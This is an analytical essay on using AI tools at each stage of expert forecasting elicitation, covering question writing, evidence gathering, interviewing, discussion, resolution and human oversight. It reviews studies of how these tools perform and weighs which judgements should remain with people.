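The company FutureSearch has tested automated question writing on a large scale. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system with four steps:

1. An AI agent with web search reads a "seed", such as a news article, and proposes one to seven rough questions about the future.
2. A second agent adds precise rules for deciding the answer.
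3. Other agents rate whether the question rewards research and good judgement, whether it is unambiguous, and whether an AI could later find the answer. Only questions with the top rating on all three go through.
4. Software groups similar questions, and a language model removes the duplicates.

In autumn 2025, the system turned 2,500 seeds into 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 of them. The first step needs web search. Without it, models generated questions such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025, even though the organisers had already postponed it to 2026. They also made up sources for the answers.

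Expert forecasters rated 149 of the remaining questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Another forecaster later resolved 100 questions by hand and decided that three should be annulled, meaning cancelled without an answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% for the human-written questions on Metaculus.

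That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the system writes better questions than people. The 95% confidence interval (1.1% to 8.4%) includes the Metaculus rate. The system also keeps only questions that look easy to resolve.

### Questions that are easy to score

A clear question may still not be worth asking. FutureSearch built its system to test AI forecasters, so its designers treat quick resolution as a primary quality of a question and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. An organiser who uses the system for an elicitation also adopts those priorities.

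Suppose a health agency wants to know how much a fall in vaccination would increase measles outbreaks over ten years. The closest question in FutureSearch's set is whether the US would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025. A published case count settles that question, but the agency would learn little from it about the effect of vaccination. If its panel answered twenty such questions, the agency could get excellent forecasts that don't help with its decision.

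Good Judgment takes its question topics from decision makers and warns that forecasting otherwise risks becoming "a parlor game". It also uses AI to generate questions, with people in the loop. The two practices are compatible because AI can generate questions from any text. An organiser could generate them from the decision maker's briefing papers, then read the questions that the system rejected as hard to resolve. The decision maker may care most about some of these, and choosing between them is partly a matter of values.

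Automated questions may be more useful as calibration questions in Cooke's classical model, where short deadlines and clear answers are an advantage, but they must still resemble the real questions. Many in FutureSearch's set were about whether a large institution would follow through on an announcement within three months, and the answer was almost always no. An expert who knows that institutions are slow would do well on these questions without knowing anything about accident rates.

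### Gathering the evidence

An AI-written evidence file can cite a source that doesn't exist, misreport a real one, or leave out an important one. A reader can catch an invented source by looking for it and a misreported one by reading it, but finding a missing one requires another search.

Bosse and colleagues found that most AI agents they had used had difficulty filling in search forms, loading content that appears only after a click, and extracting figures from long PDFs. The agents could usually still find the facts because other web pages repeated them. That is less likely for an expert panel, whose key evidence may be in a specialist database or the annex to a technical report. Newer agents may have fewer of these problems, but an organiser should test them on the databases the panel needs.

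AI tools can also mistake a lack of search results for evidence that nothing happened. FutureSearch's agents did this when asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, and got the question wrong as a result. If a tool reports "no evidence" of something in a file, the experts need to know whether it searched the right database or couldn't open it.

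Giving all the experts the same file makes omissions more serious. Suppose each of 12 experts has a 30% chance of finding a crucial study when searching alone. If their searches are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds it and can tell the others. If they all rely on one AI search with an 80% chance of finding the study, there is a 20% chance that nobody on the panel knows about it. The average expert is better informed in the second case, but the panel is more likely to miss the study.

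In practice, experts' searches overlap, so the difference would be smaller. Human organisers also give panels a common file, as WHO's did. They can keep the benefit of a common file and reduce the risk by asking each expert to contribute a source before reading it.

Some tools fetch evidence during the discussion instead. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested one with groups of four or five baseball fans who discussed 34 games by text chat. The agent followed the chat, looked for gaps or doubtful claims, searched the web and posted short messages with sources. For each game, half the groups had an agent.

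The agent reduced the fans' average error by 25% when they predicted which team would win (p = 0.006), but made no significant difference when they predicted the total number of runs (p = 0.481). An analysis of both types of question together found no significant benefit for predictions of the winner (p = 0.073). Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans were too poor at predicting runs for evidence to help. If that is right, such agents may be least useful on unfamiliar questions, even though organisers need the most help with those.

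The agent didn't recommend a team, but its choice of facts could still influence a group. In one discussion, a group's support for Boston weakened after the agent described the recent good form of San Francisco's pitcher, although the group still picked Boston, which won. Someone reading the chat afterwards could check whether the agent's facts were correct, but couldn't see which other facts it could have posted.

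### Interviewing the experts

An AI interviewer can ask each expert follow-up questions, which a questionnaire can't. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults explained their views on immigration and tariffs. Some answered an ordinary survey, while others talked to a chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions.

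People who talked to the chatbot gave 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. They took about 14 minutes, compared with 6 for the control group, and were almost as satisfied. But their views became slightly more polarised. An organiser couldn't see this from a transcript, so they should have experts record an estimate both before and after the interview. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, and the effect on experts' probabilities could be different.

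In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (2025), van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach used ChatGPT in place of the expert to answer questions about the game Dungeons & Dragons. The study therefore did not test AI interviewers. It compared ways of turning the interviews into an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a subject and how they relate.

Van den Bent and colleagues found that interviews with ChatGPT were quicker and more structured than those with human experts, but that people built more complete ontologies than the AI. The study is weak evidence for replacing experts, even at the interview stage, because it had only two human experts, one subject and one model, and the journal that reviewed it rejected it.

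Its results on record-keeping matter more for elicitation. According to one reader's notes on the study, 19% to 32% of the concepts in the AI-built ontologies did not appear in the interviews. Some of these additions may have been correct, but an expert's record should contain only what the expert said. *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context* found that ChatGPT 5 Pro reached largely the same main findings as a human analyst but linked one participant's comment to the wrong technology.

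### Connecting many small discussions

Thirty people can't easily hold one conversation, so Unanimous AI's Hyperchat system divides them into groups of four or five. An AI agent in each group picks out arguments and sends them to the other groups' agents, which post them in their own chats. The system chooses arguments that the receiving group hasn't heard and that most challenge its current view. A language model also infers from each person's messages which answer they favour and how strongly, and the system averages these inferred views into a forecast.

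In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperchat with groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans, who predicted which team would beat the bookmakers' point spread, a margin that gives each side a roughly even chance. The researchers left out six near-ties, and the groups were right about 31 of the other 50 games, or 62%.

The reported p-value of 0.059 comes from a one-sided test, used here to test only whether the groups did better than chance. A two-sided test gives about 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval for the groups' accuracy runs from about 48% to 74%. The paper also reports 68% accuracy after excluding the 12 games with the least discussion, but does not describe that cut-off as planned in advance.

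Even if the groups did beat the bookmakers, the study can't show that the AI agents helped, because no group held a discussion without them. Each participant made a private prediction before the discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues report that regular participants were right 52% of the time on average, but they don't report how often the majority of the private predictions was right. A simple vote might have done as well as Hyperchat. Each of these two sports studies has four authors, three of whom work for Unanimous AI, so an independent test comparing Hyperchat with a simple vote would be particularly valuable.

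Inferring experts' forecasts from their messages may also give cautious writers less weight than those who sound certain. Protocols such as Delphi and IDEA are meant to reduce that kind of influence. Asking every expert for a private final estimate would avoid this problem.

### Finding common ground

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, helps groups agree on a statement rather than a number. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people on social and political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The system is old by AI standards. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments took place in April and May 2023 and the underlying model was Chinchilla.

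Each participant first writes an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner. Participants then criticise the statement, the system produces revised versions, and the group votes again.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, and their views moved closer together. But the questions were about values and had no correct answer. Agreement on a forecast is useful only if the group has moved towards the truth, and a system that produces widely acceptable wording could hide a disagreement that the decision maker needs to know about.

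Critics also object to using approval as the measure of success. According to the review in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a common theme in their arguments is that participants must be able to trace, contest and change how the system represents them. This matters for experts too, because an expert can approve a group statement without noticing that it omits their strongest argument.

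### Do summaries keep minority reasons?

A summary that omits a minority view may omit the correct one. Even a summary that mentions the minority view can pressure whoever holds it, as happened in the simulated ransomware panel.

The Habermas Machine represented minority views fairly well. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that its first statements weighted minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that its revised statements gave them more than proportional weight. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes that AI and human statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.

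When general-purpose models summarize opinions, they show a small but consistent bias against people who consider themselves a minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models' summaries of sets of 1,000 opinions about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented these people less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

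These scores came from a model trained on human ratings, and the model agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48). The study compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show that a human facilitator would do better. The views of a panel of 12 are also easier to summarise than those of 1,000 members of the public.

People who felt they were in the minority often expressed uncertainty, and the researchers think this caused the bias by making models more likely to overlook them. In an expert panel, a summary that keeps confident claims and drops doubts could make the whole panel overconfident in the next round.

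Asking another chatbot to check the summary is a poor solution. The correlation between general-purpose models' ratings of the summaries and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. Special prompts can help, but *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that one such method works less consistently with smaller models.

### Resolving the questions

FutureSearch also used AI to resolve its questions. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents searched for each answer, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent decided the 131 cases (8.7%) in which they disagreed. In the human check of 100 questions, the system had given two wrong yes-or-no answers and answered two questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

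The system was particularly bad at identifying questions with no valid answer. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, although the human check implies that nearly 60 should have been annulled. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. One question asked whether a US government page would list new road-safety grants between two dates. Gemini gave an answer based on the page's "last updated" date, which was in that period. Opus either found archived copies of the page or recognised that it couldn't verify the answer.

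Wrong resolutions distort forecasters' scores, and they penalise confident forecasters most. If a forecaster gives probability p to what really happened, a wrong resolution changes the Brier score from (1 − p)² to p², an increase of:

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

If 2% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster who correctly gives 95% loses 0.018 on average and one who correctly gives 75% loses 0.010. The gap between the two best models in FutureSearch's test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, was only 0.015. Gemini agents had resolved most of the questions, so any mistakes Gemini 3 Pro shared with them could have slightly helped it come first. An organiser who compares people with an AI forecaster should therefore have a person or a different model resolve the questions.

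Accuracy also varies by subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a test by the company Chainlink Labs in which an AI resolver was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84% to 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) describes how disputes work on UMA, which settles questions for the prediction market Polymarket. People can challenge a proposed answer, and holders of UMA's tokens then vote. The vote decides who gets paid, but it can't repair an ambiguous question. An elicitation would do better with a named person who can annul the question and must explain why.

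### Which mistakes can a person find cheaply?

A person can quickly check what an AI tool has produced, but finding what it left out or how it changed the experts' views usually requires a separate search, an earlier estimate or another panel to compare against.

| Task | A cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question writing | Ask two people how they would resolve several imagined outcomes | A more useful question that nobody wrote |
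| Evidence file | Open the sources behind the main claims | Sources the tool never found |
| Interview record | Ask the expert to correct it | A change in the expert's view during the interview |
| Summary of rationales | Ask each expert whether their main reason is there | The effect of the summary's emphasis on the panel |
| Choosing which arguments to pass on | Read the messages the tool posted | The arguments it held back |
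| Resolution | Review the cases in which the AI resolvers disagree | Mistakes they all made |

The human check took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI help, so reviewing all 1,499 resolutions would take about 325 hours, compared with 28 hours for the 131 disputed ones. Checking a random 50 of the undisputed answers would take another 11 hours. If the checker found no mistakes in that sample, the error rate among undisputed answers would probably be below 6%.

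The same approach works for evidence files. An organiser can pick a few questions at random, have a specialist search without AI, and compare the results. Facilitation is much harder to check this way, because the experts' first discussion of a question would influence their second. An organiser would have to give two comparable panels different facilitators, and few projects have enough experts for that.

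## Which judgements should remain with people?

People should decide what to forecast, which harms count, how much evidence is enough to act on and how to treat disagreement, because these choices give a forecast its purpose. A person also has to answer for the result. Most of the other work in an elicitation, including much of the estimating, should stay with people only as long as they improve the result.

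An organiser can tell whether a reason for involving a person depends on the AI system's limits by asking whether the agency would still want that person if the system forecast as well as anyone could. Suppose an agency employs a forecaster because she can read local newspapers that its system can't open. That reason would no longer apply once the system could open them. But even with a better system, the agency would still need an official to decide whether a 5% chance of flooding justifies closing a hospital.

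### Reasons that lapse as systems improve

A common argument for keeping people involved is that experience has taught them how things tend to go. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that he now considers this less important. He thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, while an AI system has time to do it. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

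De Neufville has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which he discloses, but he also lists what the systems still do badly. They can't read some web pages that people can, they sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make. He expects the reading problem to be fairly easy to fix and the others to be harder, though he notes that human forecasters have those faults too. Each fault is a good reason to involve a person now, but an organiser should check every few months whether that reason still holds.

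### Where people work when the forecast is automatic

For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning bots for an AI forecasting tournament. The rules barred the builders from intervening in their bots' forecasts, so they could use their judgement only in other parts of the work.

Much of the work went into finding sources and getting data from them. One builder described how a person forecasting the price of plywood would sensibly look at Home Depot, an American hardware chain. A bot would struggle to get the data because Home Depot restricts automated access. The builder ended up collecting data from various sites in a private database that the bot could search.

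Some bots made inferences that many people would have expected only from a human. One question depended on how many cities a website would list. A bot took a screenshot of the page, counted 29 dots, and determined that the page dated from 2022. It found on LinkedIn that the page's author had since changed jobs, concluded that an update was unlikely, and gave 29 a probability of 90%. Its builder, who finished in the top five, had prompted it to be curious and later added this case to the prompt as an example to follow.

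The builders' forecasting experience was less useful in designing the bots' reasoning. One builder, drawing on ideas from professional forecasting, combined 54 predictions from low, middle and high scenarios. Another adjusted the confidence scores of eight predictions before averaging them. Both bots were among the less competitive in the group, and the top-five builder found that elaborate additions usually made the forecasts worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 15 interviews with no controlled comparison, but it is a reason for organisers to hesitate before adding an elaborate human step to a system that already works.

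Builders also read their bots' logs. A team of two estimated that this took at least half of its development time. Once the bots were running, the time fell to between ten minutes a day and a couple of hours a month, and several builders looked mainly at forecasts that surprised them. This saves time but can miss faults that don't produce surprising forecasts. For example, one builder's software sometimes damaged the instructions it sent to the models, but the models still returned answers that looked reasonable, though they were probably worse.

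Better tools could take over most of this work. Dhawka and colleagues speculate that people will still have to reach and read some sources, and to judge how far a market's forecast on one question applies to a slightly different one. These reasons for involving people are also about performance, and the interviews do not measure how much having a person do either task would improve a forecast.

People had already made the remaining choices when the builders started. Human experts wrote the questions and the rules for resolving them, and the bots were ranked on accuracy, regardless of how much harm a mistake might do. An agency that adopts a winning bot still has to make those choices itself.

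### Values and the cost of error

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that experts can't fully separate facts from values when their mistakes have consequences for others, though many people would leave facts to experts and values to politicians. Her argument relies on inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist needs a rule for when the evidence is enough, and a sensible rule depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

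Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers compare rats that received dioxin with rats that didn't, and set a level of statistical significance for treating a difference as real. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to regulation that costs industry too much, and missed effects leave the public with too little protection. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million when Douglas was writing.

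Values can also affect the data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists re-examined the rats' liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

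A pathologist will underestimate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless and overestimate it by calling every one cancerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally stop the pathologist from thinking about these consequences. Here it couldn't do so completely, because most of the borderline growths were in rats given the two higher doses, which had visibly damaged their livers.

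The main objection, which Douglas attributes to Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, is that the people who use the science should weigh the consequences. Expert elicitation seems well suited to that arrangement, because the experts report probabilities and the decision maker supplies the costs. Suppose an unnecessary evacuation costs F, and a failure to evacuate before a flood costs M. If p is the probability of a flood, evacuating has the lower expected cost when:

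p > F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary evacuation costs $1 million and a missed flood costs $20 million, officials should evacuate above a probability of about 4.8%. If they value the harm from a missed flood at $5 million instead, the threshold rises to about 16.7%. A 10% forecast would therefore justify evacuation in the first case but not the second, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which valuation the officials hold.

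Douglas replies that scientists have already risked error before they reach a conclusion, and the decision maker never hears about most of those risks. For example, a tumour count doesn't show how many borderline growths it includes. The same is true in an elicitation. WHO's exclusion of contamination in the kitchen suits someone regulating farms much better than someone planning a kitchen hygiene campaign, but neither can see the exclusion in the final percentage.

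Her reply is convincing, but an AI system could still classify every slide, provided that a person chose how it should treat borderline cases. It could also classify the slides twice, once calling every borderline growth harmless and once calling it cancerous, and report both counts. Few human panels could do that. The danger is that the system's training or prompt will determine how it treats borderline cases without anyone deciding whether that treatment suits the problem.

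Inductive risk also depends to some extent on accuracy. A perfect slide classifier would make no mistakes, so nobody would have to weigh the consequences of errors. But some uncertainty about the future will remain however good a forecasting system is. Even if a 10% flood forecast is perfectly calibrated, officials still have to choose between risking an unnecessary evacuation and risking a flood in an occupied town.

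Douglas allows people to use their values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not to adjust findings or to see what they want to see in the data. For a forecast, this means that cautious officials should lower the threshold for action and leave the probability alone. If three people in turn each double a probability to be on the safe side, the final figure is eight times too high, and the decision maker may then add another safety margin.

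### Who owns the final estimate?

In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake risk at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other bodies sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how such studies should use experts. The current guidelines for the committee's method, the third set, are the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

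The method makes a named team responsible for the final probability distribution. The team gathers the available data and models, and invites specialists to defend competing models in front of one another. It then builds a distribution that covers the best estimate, the spread around it and the outer limits of what experts could defend. A separate panel reviews the work as it proceeds and must write a closing letter before the review is complete.

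NRC tells the team to leave out models it considers indefensible, rather than give them a small weight for the sake of inclusiveness, and to document the reasons. A simulated panel that averages every answer would not meet this requirement unless someone had first judged which answers belonged in the average.

NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) extends the idea to other subjects under the name "independent intellectual ownership". The sponsor legally owns the report, but the panel takes responsibility for whether the results are robust and defensible. Every expert must therefore have access to all the inputs and judge as an individual, not as an employer's representative.

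These guidelines emphasize ownership because nobody can score the result. NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a team has represented the range of defensible views correctly, and that such a test would make the study unnecessary. Confidence has to come from how the team worked and whether the reviewers endorse it. An AI system's record on short-term questions can't substitute for such a test.

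A team can take full responsibility for an estimate and still be wrong. Without a test, nobody can show that the team did better than an AI system would have. So the SSHAC argument supports human ownership of forecasts that can't be scored, but it gives much less reason to prefer a human estimate when scoring is possible.

A team could also own a distribution that an AI system had drafted. Engineers take responsibility for results they could never calculate by hand. The National Academies' review of the original SSHAC report distinguished collecting expert opinion consistently from calculating the hazard from it, and software can do that calculation. The team would own the distribution if it could explain to the review panel why the draft included one model and excluded another. Signing the result would not be enough if the team's only explanation was that the AI system had made those choices.

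### Whether to ask for a forecast at all

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) considers when policymakers should use elicitation at all, and notes that some topics have no experts. Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It should build on the best research available and be used only when that research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. NRC similarly tells its staff to collect data instead if they can, and not to choose elicitation merely to save money.

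The time and cost of a human panel discourage people from using one frivolously, and AI forecasts remove that obstacle. When the author of Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States by 2040, he got 7% in five minutes for $8. A chatbot will also give a probability on subjects where no one has any expertise, and that number looks the same as one based on decades of data. A person therefore has to decide whether a study would be more useful than another estimate.

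The same example shows how much the wording of a question matters. The system gave a low figure partly because the United States doesn't routinely track colds, so a real reduction might be impossible to demonstrate. That affects whether the question would resolve as "yes", but it may not matter to a donor who wants fewer people to be ill. The system suggested asking instead about a smaller reduction by 2035, and only the donor could say which version mattered. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's director of research, told a conference at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that forecasters should start with questions that policymakers care about, rather than with the academic literature.

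Morgan is also concerned that combining experts' judgements doesn't always make sense. Toxicologists disagree about whether chemicals like dioxin have a safe dose. Suppose five experts think that a low dose causes no cancer and five think that it causes 10 cases per million people. Their average is 5 per million, which none of them believes. A regulator who finds the two theories equally plausible and wants the expected number of cases can reasonably use the average. But a regulator choosing what to research next, or wanting to guard against the worse case, needs to know that the panel is split.

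Some disagreements among experts are partly about values. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts' opinions could differ over whether to ban the chemicals or keep using them until there was enough proof of harm. This dispute is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete, so more accurate toxicology would not settle it. Participants also defined "policy action" differently, and they wanted an "I don't know" option in place of "very low confidence". An AI tool could spot both problems in the answers, but the people who will have to defend the choice should decide whether to report the dispute over the ban as science or as politics.

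### What people learn by forecasting

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, offers a reason for keeping people involved that doesn't depend on how accurate they are. He compares using an AI forecast to having a chatbot write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has missed the thinking that goes into drafting one. Scenario planning similarly gets experts and decision makers to think together about possible futures, which can be useful even if they never settle on a number.

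There is some evidence for a benefit of this kind. Harford cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that participants in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarised. He suggests this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. This finding doesn't establish that a panel of engineers would make better decisions after estimating the failure rate of a valve.

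The benefit also goes only to those who take part. A minister who just reads the report misses it, whether the report comes from a human panel or an AI system. If the aim is to improve decision makers' thinking, they have to do some of the forecasting themselves, which they are rarely asked to do in conventional elicitation.

Harford's argument also doesn't require anyone to use the participants' forecasts. Officials could spend a morning estimating the risk of a drought, compare their reasons with an AI system's, and then plan with the system's number if the system has the better record. They would still keep most of what they learned. Taking part is worth the time for decisions that an organisation will face repeatedly or that its leaders will have to explain, but probably not for hundreds of routine estimates.

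### The case for leaving the forecast alone

The opposing case is strongest where an AI system has a good record on similar questions. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives a 10% chance of a flood, and officials use the first set of costs from the evacuation example. Evacuating has an expected cost of $0.9 million from a false alarm, and staying has an expected cost of $2 million from a missed flood. If an official lowers the forecast to 3% because it feels too high, the town stays, which costs $1.1 million more on average. When some of the harm is deaths, the official's wish to remain involved is a poor reason to accept more of them.

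Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy, so a well-credentialed person's changes to an AI system's estimates won't necessarily improve them. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman call on policymakers to test experts and hold them accountable for their estimates. An organiser who demands a long scored record from an AI system but accepts a professor's override on reputation applies a double standard.

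People may also reject a forecast because they dislike it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that this was not a question on which AI forecasts could be trusted. He may be right, because AI experts have, he notes, predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters have. But he admits that he rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views.

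Insisting on human involvement can also leave decision makers without a forecast. De Neufville argues that a single probability is often of little use to them, because they need to know why something is likely, what would change that and how the alternatives compare. Bringing people together to analyse this is often too slow and expensive. An AI system can answer a series of follow-up questions, and a rule that humans must produce every estimate would deny that help to most organisations. De Neufville says the question is now how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

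For short-term questions with a relevant scored record, organisers should usually accept these arguments. If people's changes make forecasts worse, organisers should stop allowing them. They can still include a separate human forecast in a statistical pool if it reduces the pool's error.

The arguments are much weaker where no such record exists, as with the safe dose of a chemical. An AI estimate may still be better than the panel's, but the organiser could only guess whether it was. A decision maker should hear from people who can defend their reasons.

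People also have to decide what to do with a forecast, however accurate it is. The treaty's supporters could accept a forecast of 1% and carry on if they thought success valuable enough and had no better use for the money. An official who thinks an evacuation plan undervalues elderly residents should raise the assumed harm from a missed flood, so that colleagues can see the change and argue about it, rather than hide the reason by altering the probability to get the same decision.

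An AI system might eventually predict what the public wants better than an official can. Its predictions would be useful evidence about people's preferences, but a correct prediction of how a town would vote does not give anyone the authority to act as if the town had voted.

Someone also has to be responsible for what happens. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the Harvard Kennedy School conference, wants predictive tools to inform officials' decisions, with a person taking responsibility before anyone carries out a consequential action. Taken literally, this could be dangerous in an emergency, when waiting for approval may do more harm than a false alarm. But officials can take responsibility in advance by approving a rule, for example that sirens sound automatically above a stated probability. They are then responsible for the threshold and for maintaining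 the system, and nobody has to approve each alarm.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A widely trusted prediction that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the failure it predicted. The AI system that made the forecast would score well, although the bank might have survived without it. Harford is also concerned that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems whose forecasts people may come to trust. People should therefore decide whether to release a forecast, and to whom, even when they have no doubt about its accuracy.

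### Who should do what at each stage

In the table, "decide" means people make the choice, perhaps after seeing an AI tool's draft. "Approve" means a tool does the work, but its result takes effect only once a person with the power to reject it agrees. "Audit" means the tool's results take effect and people check a sample of them.

| Stage | People should | Reason | What would change the answer |
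|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether to elicit, and the question | Decide | It depends on what the decision maker needs to know | No accuracy result; a tool could draft more if decision makers kept choosing its questions over their own |
| Setting the costs of each kind of error | Decide | Different people bear those costs | No accuracy result; software could apply costs that an accountable body had fixed |
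| Choosing experts | Approve | Someone must answer for conflicts of interest and missing viewpoints | Panels chosen by a tool scoring better on calibration questions while remaining as varied |
| Preparing evidence | Approve | Tools miss sources and can't open others | Specialists' separate searches repeatedly finding nothing important that the tool missed |
| Estimating what will soon resolve | Audit | The best systems are about as accurate as top forecasters | Scored human forecasts that still reduce the error when pooled with the system's |
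| Estimating what may never resolve | Decide | Nobody can score the answer, so someone must be able to defend it | A strong AI record on closely related questions with known answers |
| Discussion and revision | Approve | A summary can change what experts believe | Trials with comparable panels in which AI facilitation improves accuracy and keeps minority reasons |
| Aggregation | Decide the rule, audit the calculation | Weights and exclusions need a defence; arithmetic doesn't | Scored questions showing that a different rule works better |
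| Reporting | Decide | An average can hide a split, and publication can affect events | Evidence that readers make the same decisions without seeing the split |
| Resolution | Decide disputed cases, audit the rest | Ambiguous questions need a ruling that someone can explain | A higher or lower error rate in random checks |
| Acting on the forecast | Decide, or approve a rule in advance | Someone must answer for the consequences | Evidence on whether delay or mistaken automatic action does more harm |

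## When does human review of an AI forecast catch errors?

Human review is most likely to improve an AI forecast when the reviewer has important information that the model lacks, such as news of a strike that began this morning. Reviewers who act only on a feeling that a number is wrong tend to make little difference, and sometimes they make the forecast worse. Most of the evidence comes from people who adjusted statistical forecasts of sales or the weather. There is still little evidence about people adjusting forecasts from today's language models.

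### What a reviewer needs

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or answering for the harm it does.

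Some of the policies ask for "meaningful" review, which generally means that reviewers understand the algorithm, can overrule it and don't rely on it too heavily. This is hard because a reviewer has to judge how likely an event is, as a forecaster does, and also whether the model or their own opinion is more likely to be wrong in that case. Reviewers may have little time for this. In Hindi (2025), *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Green points out that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

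*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, enough control over their own actions (which tiredness can weaken) and intentions that fit the role. An official who receives a flood probability without a rationale can reject it but can't see what is wrong with it. A hydrologist may notice that the model used last month's river level, but she can't fix the error if the agency only lets her comment.

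Some errors in a forecast are much easier to see than others. If an AI system misreads a deadline or cites a repealed law, a reviewer can find the mistake by checking the source. If it reads everything correctly but gives 30% where 15% would be right, nothing in its output will show the error. The reviewer then needs another estimate and a reason to trust it more than the AI's.

Even a fairly good reviewer can do more harm than good if errors are rare. Suppose an agency has someone review 200 forecasts, 10 of which contain a serious error. The reviewer corrects six of the 10 but also makes 19 (10%) of the other 190 worse. The review improves overall accuracy only if the average correction helps more than three times as much as the average wrong change hurts.

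### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

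These rules cover several of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, but Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

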